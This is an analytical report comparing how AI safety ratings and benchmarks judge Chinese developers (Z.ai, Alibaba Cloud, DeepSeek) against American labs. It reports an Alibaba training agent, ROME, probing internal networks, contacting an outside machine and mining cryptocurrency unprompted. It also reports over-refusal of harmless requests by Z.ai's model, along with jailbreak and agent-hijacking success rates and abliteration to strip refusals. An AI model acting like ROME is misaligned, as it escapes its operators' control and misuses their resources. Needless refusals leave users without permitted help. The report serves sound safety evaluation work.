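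Stanford CRFM found that American companies scored higher on average than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about who uses their models after release, what effects the models have, and who is accountable for them. Risk thresholds belong to a different part of the index, so they can't explain most of this difference. The averages also depend heavily on individual companies. The nine American companies average about 43, but only about 37 without IBM. The four others are the two Chinese companies, Mistral and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They average about 35, a figure raised by AI21 Labs' score of 66.

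DeepSeek lost many points on subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company four of the first 15 points, which cover training data. For instance, DeepSeek had disclosed that its base model was trained on web pages and e-books, but not which of this material it had crawled itself and which came from existing datasets.

Some of the Chinese shortfall may come from companies not writing their own transparency reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote them, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored considerably higher. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic did not, so the researchers searched for information on those three themselves. The lack of reports from Alibaba and DeepSeek fits the idea that a missing framework is one symptom of a company's reticence.

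DeepSeek got about 80% of the leaders' score on the transparency index but only 5% on AI Lab Watch. Reticence does not explain this difference. A better explanation is that AI Lab Watch considers only extreme risks, where the leading three have done far more research and testing than anyone else. The transparency index gives points for open weights and for technical details such as a model's architecture, which open-weight developers tend to provide. In the AI Safety Index, too, the Chinese developers came closest to the leaders in Current Harms. The gap seems to be wider in ratings that focus more on catastrophic risks, whether or not they count safety frameworks.

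Three ratings are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. AI Lab Watch records one person's judgements about companies in mid-2025, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese company in it. The transparency index includes an indicator for the water used in training, which has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. DeepSeek's 32 points do not show that the company is nearly as careful as Anthropic. Neither rating covers Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese developer in the Summer 2026 index.

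The ratings weaken the strong claim but don't refute it. DeepSeek is far behind in a rating with no category for frameworks, and other companies that had frameworks are almost as far behind. Alibaba and DeepSeek are below average in a rating where thresholds count for one point in 100.

### Whether to grade the document at all

SaferAI now grades only frameworks, but in 2024 it graded everything a company had made public, including research papers and system cards (reports that developers publish with their models). Its researchers now think that was a mistake, partly because a paper may describe something the company has since stopped doing. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but an outsider can't tell from the paper whether the practice continued. Unlike a paper, a framework formally commits the company to keep doing what it describes.

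They also thought the old method was unfair to companies that publish little, because a large company with many papers had more chances to earn marks. This is a good argument for grading frameworks. Chinese developers could benefit from that approach, because a company that doesn't want to publish much could improve its score with one carefully written policy.

The best argument for grading the document is that outsiders can later compare it with what the company does. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded on tests of cyber capabilities. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted them. Outsiders could see the change because xAI had published both versions.

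The argument against the grade is that it rewards drafting. SaferAI's researchers calculate that a company could score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic, by adopting the best provision on each subject from the twelve frameworks. On paper, this would mostly involve copying. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company could set a threshold so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching it, or hire an auditor with too little expertise, and still get the marks.

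G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third of the twelve with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which the researchers disclose. This doesn't mean that they favoured G42, but it suggests that people who know what raters want can write a document that scores well. G42's score is no reason to think that its models are safer than Google DeepMind's.

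Companies also don't always keep their promises. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. In the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice across the industry.

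SaferAI's researchers concede that their method may underrate a company with strong safeguards and a sparse document, and overrate one that promises a lot and does little. They answer that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits, and that their criteria cover only practices a company ought to describe in public. They think that if detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, the framework is serving its purpose. Under California's SB 53, fines can reach $1 million per violation.

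That is a good reason to mark down a company without a framework, as long as readers treat the low mark as a judgement on its accountability. It does not justify concluding that the company has no safeguards. The researchers also conclude that current frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account, because so much of the language is discretionary. If so, outsiders may have lost less from the lack of frameworks at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud than the companies' grades suggest.

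Grading companies on what they do avoids rewarding empty promises, but raters cannot see most of the work they have to judge. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, and another called it silly to give scores based on guesswork. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, since they conveyed information that a more cautious design would lose.

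His reply is reasonable for large differences, such as Anthropic's 27% and DeepSeek's 1%. It is less convincing for the two-point gap between DeepSeek and xAI, which a slightly different judgement about either company could erase. SaferAI's scores also involve judgement, but its researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 marks, so a company that disagrees can cite the sentence it thinks they misread. DeepSeek had no such sentence to cite in 2025, and a rater looking for its safety work could easily have missed some of it.

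## What tests show about safeguards in Chinese models

A developer can have good safeguards without describing them publicly. If this were true of the three Chinese developers, their low grades would reflect their documentation more than the safety of their models. Tests are the best way to find out, because outsiders can run them even if a company publishes nothing.

Test results for Chinese models vary by type of harm. On everyday harms such as abusive or discriminatory output, Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's models do about as well as Google DeepMind's. DeepSeek's safeguards against catastrophic misuse, meaning help with weapons or major cyberattacks, are weak, and Z.ai's are mixed. There is little public evidence of how well any of the three Chinese developers could keep control of its own systems.

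### Everyday harms

In the Current Harms domain, the panel mostly grades how models behave and what has gone wrong, rather than what companies have promised. In Summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- there, three steps above Meta and one below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek got a D-. The Future of Life Institute gave the panel results it had collected in May 2026 from four sets of safety benchmarks.

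| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6 Max Preview | GLM 5.1 | V4 Pro |
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
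| Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, and its score is the share that a model properly refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and four other qualities. The Center for AI Safety's six tests measure qualities including honesty under pressure and resistance to attack.

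Alibaba Cloud's model beat Google DeepMind's on all four benchmarks and had the best HELM Safety score of any company's model. Z.ai's model had the best score on AIR-Bench. If only benchmarks counted, both companies would have a good case for a C, the grade Google DeepMind received. That extra grade step would add only 0.05 points to each company's overall score.

Some of these averages are less comparable than they look. Google DeepMind's HELM Safety score leaves out a zero on a test of social bias, and including it would lower the score to 0.70. The zero may be a formatting problem, because the test requires an exact match with the right answer. Alibaba Cloud's average from the Center for AI Safety leaves out a test of attacks on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Z.ai and DeepSeek did badly on that test. If Alibaba Cloud had the same result as Z.ai, its average would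 be 59.6, slightly worse than Google DeepMind's.

Z.ai's high refusal rate probably extends to many harmless requests. The company's GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness. Every other model scored at least 0.75.

DeepSeek's results are more uneven. V4 Pro scored 0.98 on a set of simple harmful requests but only 0.68 on HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. Z.ai's HarmBench score was 0.80 and Alibaba Cloud's was 0.99. DeepSeek's model seems to refuse direct harmful requests but comply more often when users try to jailbreak it.

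Meta had no results on any of the four sets. Reviewers marked it down for its record on child safety, which included a $375 million jury verdict, and for chatbots that acted as sexual companions. Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's higher grades are therefore not evidence that their models behave better than Meta's.

The three Chinese developers have also had ordinary security and privacy failures. The security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing over a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek locked it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning but never replied. China's cybersecurity authorities named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorised. Alibaba does not let users stop it from training on their conversations once it has removed identifying details.

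The grading sheet lists no lawsuits against the Chinese companies over suicides or violent deaths, but several against OpenAI and Google. This is weak evidence that the Chinese companies' products are safer, because most of those cases come from American courts, where a company with mainly Chinese users is less likely to be sued. Reviewers also warned that a model with good benchmark scores has only shown "basic functionality", and the institute treats the scores as a minimum standard.

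### What Chinese law requires before release

Chinese law probably explains some of the good results on everyday harms. Rules from 2023 require a company to file its algorithm with the authorities and complete a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's binding rules also cover labels on AI-generated content, records of where training data came from, and what a model must refuse.

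A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators refer to it when judging compliance with the binding rules, so companies have little choice about following it. Authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service, or have its app removed from app stores, and few voluntary frameworks are backed by such penalties.

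The assessment mostly covers content and data. A company must show that its model will refuse to produce material Chinese law forbids, including politically subversive and discriminatory content. Training for these refusals should also raise a model's score on a benchmark such as AIR-Bench, which tests refusals across hundreds of categories.

The assessment need not cover the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. The institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks or defines how to assess them. A company could therefore pass without finding out whether its model can break into computer systems, escape its operators' control, or help someone make a biological weapon. This may be starting to change, since AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

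The duty also falls on companies that provide a service. A developer could meet it partly with filters on its Chinese chatbot, but those filters would not apply to people abroad who download the model's weights.

### Tests of catastrophic misuse

DeepSeek has the clearest record because outsiders have tested several generations of its models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when CAISI used public jailbreaks, these models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95% to 100% of tests, while American models complied with 5% to 12% of the same requests. NIST added that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to agent hijacking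 (prompt injection aimed at agents).

DeepSeek's next-generation model, V4 Pro, did no better. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. In every area, low-skilled attackers could get past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous model also worked unchanged on V4 Pro. This failure is especially damaging for DeepSeek because routine testing against known attacks should have caught it.

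Z.ai's safeguards are better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026, after the index's evidence cutoff. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests in both cases, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

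CAISI also tried to hijack agents running on GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did much worse on requests with no stated malicious purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Security researchers do this work for legitimate reasons, so a developer may not want its model to refuse every time. But if a model only refuses requests that sound malicious, an attacker can avoid refusal by not mentioning the purpose.

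GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that the model's refusals are weak, but not how useful its answers would be.

There is less evidence on Alibaba Cloud's flagship model. One Center for AI Safety test consists of expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. The Future of Life Institute counts lower scores as better, so the scores appear to be the share of questions each model answered.

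| Developer | Model | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 43.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 84.0% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 98.4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 99.5% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 100.0% |

All three Chinese models did badly, but so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite Google DeepMind's framework.

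Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. In July 2025, CAICT, the research institute behind the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, rated 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two of DeepSeek's. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model posed controllable risk, three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two were presumably high risk. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so they help little in comparing the three companies.

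CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, because its work supports NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. It also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its service, while the American models in the safeguard tests had their makers' filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's service could give different results. The comparison is therefore unfair to that service, but it is a reasonable test of what people get when they download the model.

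FAR.AI is not a government body, though it has tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Its results for DeepSeek are so close to CAISI's that bias is unlikely to explain them.

A better defence is that less capable models don't need safeguards as strong. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. On a full set of tasks like the ten that GLM-5.2 never refused, it scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for its Mythos Preview. A less capable model that helps everyone may do less harm than a stronger one that occasionally fails to refuse.

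This defence gets weaker as the models improve. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. If that gap holds, abilities that American developers restrict could soon be available in a model anyone can download.

### Why open weights limit filters and monitoring

Developers protect a model with refusal training, which changes its weights, and with filters, monitoring and account bans, which run on their own servers. When a developer publishes the weights, only the protection from refusal training is included.

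People who download a model can run it without a filter, and the developer cannot see what they ask. They can also remove the refusals by training the model further or by editing its weights, a technique called abliteration. CAISI tested only what people could achieve through prompts, and it treats its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their best models, and the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in those models. Alibaba Cloud publishes the weights of many Qwen models but keeps its flagship Max models closed, so it can filter and monitor the use of its strongest models. Z.ai and DeepSeek cannot do this once people have downloaded theirs.

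Monitoring can help a developer detect and stop misuse of a model it hosts. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to try to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer could not have seen the activity or cut off access.

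Emergency measures have the same limit. Z.ai told the institute that it can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this in the past year. A rollback would protect users of Z.ai's own service but would not affect copies on other people's machines.

As Mistral says, customers can build in their own controls, and many businesses will, but someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital won't add a filter against cyberattacks.

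Open weights also have benefits. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without access to Z.ai's service, and a law firm can run the model without sending its clients' data to Z.ai. The index treats private hosting as good for privacy but open weights as a risk, because people can strip out the safeguards.

An open-weight developer can test for the worst case before release. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models by training versions of them to be good at dangerous biological and cyber tasks. It did not do the same for GPT-5.5, explaining that it does not release that model's weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek do release weights, so by that reasoning they need such tests more than OpenAI does. Z.ai appears to have reported one in the institute's survey, covering deception and autonomy but not biology or cyberattacks.

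DeepSeek's new rule on testing models without server protections addresses part of the problem, but less of it than holding back the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

### Loss of control

The most concrete evidence comes from an accident at Alibaba. During a routine training run, an agent called ROME began probing the company's internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do any of this. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's firewall, rather than the research team, detected the activity. The suspicious traffic repeatedly coincided with particular training sessions. Alibaba's researchers then described the incident in a paper.

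Alibaba's approach to safety has two layers. The second is general security, and the firewall worked as that layer should. But ROME had already used the company's processors and reached an outside machine, so the containment around the training run was inadequate. OpenAI's containment later proved inadequate too, in the Hugging Face attack.

Reviewers credited Alibaba for having "properly addressed" the incident, but they may have given Alibaba Cloud credit for Z.ai's emergency preparations. Below the account of ROME, the grading sheet lists emergency measures from the company survey, including a live drill, tested rollbacks and a 24-hour duty roster. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, and the listed measures match Z.ai's answers. They are missing from Z.ai's own entry on incidents, although other parts of the report do credit Z.ai for them.

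Z.ai's survey answers are the best evidence of unpublished safeguards. The company said it released the same version of its model that it had put through final safety tests. It also said it has an internal plan for keeping human-level AI under control, which it had not published because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain.

The survey also seems to show that Z.ai records and analyses its staff's use of its models, monitors it live, and automatically edits suspicious outputs. The survey's published layout makes it hard to be sure that these answers are Z.ai's, but the institute separately credits the company with measures against threats from internal use. Another answer, probably also Z.ai's, describes a policy of telling regulators if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk, but outsiders don't know what that limit is because the company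 hasn't published a framework.

A framework would describe measures like these, so writing one could earn Z.ai credit for work it already does. But the Future of Life Institute cannot check what companies tell it, and Z.ai said that no independent organisation had tested its latest model for dangerous capabilities before release. In its winter edition, the institute noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risk, and gave it a D+ for Risk Assessment. Restoring that grade would raise Z.ai's overall score by about 0.22 points.

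Tests of the models offer only indirect evidence about safeguards. In a test of whether models lie under pressure, where lower scores are better, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 15.8, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7's 17.1 and much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 53.8. DeepSeek scored 32.6 and Alibaba Cloud 38.5. Honesty makes a model easier to supervise, but a good score does not show that its developer could stop an agent that misbehaved.

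Two Chinese organisations measure frontier risks more directly. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has tested models for dangers such as scheming, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It found that some models needed closer attention but none had crossed its red lines. The tests mainly measure what the models can or tend to do, so a model might stay below a red line simply because it isn't capable enough.

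The other is Concordia AI, whose monitoring platform covers 15 developers from several countries. The platform tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so part of the rise could reflect a change in measurement. These findings also cover the industry as a whole and don't show that Chinese developers did worse than others.

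### Developer by developer

| | Everyday harms | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Fairly good | Mixed | Some controls reported, none verified |
| Alibaba Cloud | Good | One poor result, otherwise too little evidence | One failure, which its firewall caught |
| DeepSeek | Uneven | Weak | Too little evidence |

Z.ai has the best case that its grades leave out real safeguards. GLM-5.2 resists many known attacks, and the company reports controls that it hasn't publicly described. But the model's refusals cover too little in biology and cyberattacks, and users can remove them from the published weights. A full account of Z.ai's work would justify somewhat higher grades, but not close to those of the leading three.

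The evidence on Alibaba Cloud is too thin to settle the question. Its flagship model did very well on most everyday benchmarks, and the panel has already given the company credit for that. Alibaba runs the model on its own servers, so it could have strong filters against catastrophic misuse. No published test of the complete service shows whether it does, though the virology result is a reason to doubt it.

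DeepSeek does not appear to have good safeguards against misuse that its grades fail to reflect. Two independent groups tested models from successive generations and got past the protections almost every time. DeepSeek's own service may have filters that tests on downloaded weights would miss, but those filters would not prevent misuse of copies that people run elsewhere. Both tests came before DeepSeek's December policy, so they cannot show whether its next model will be harder to misuse.
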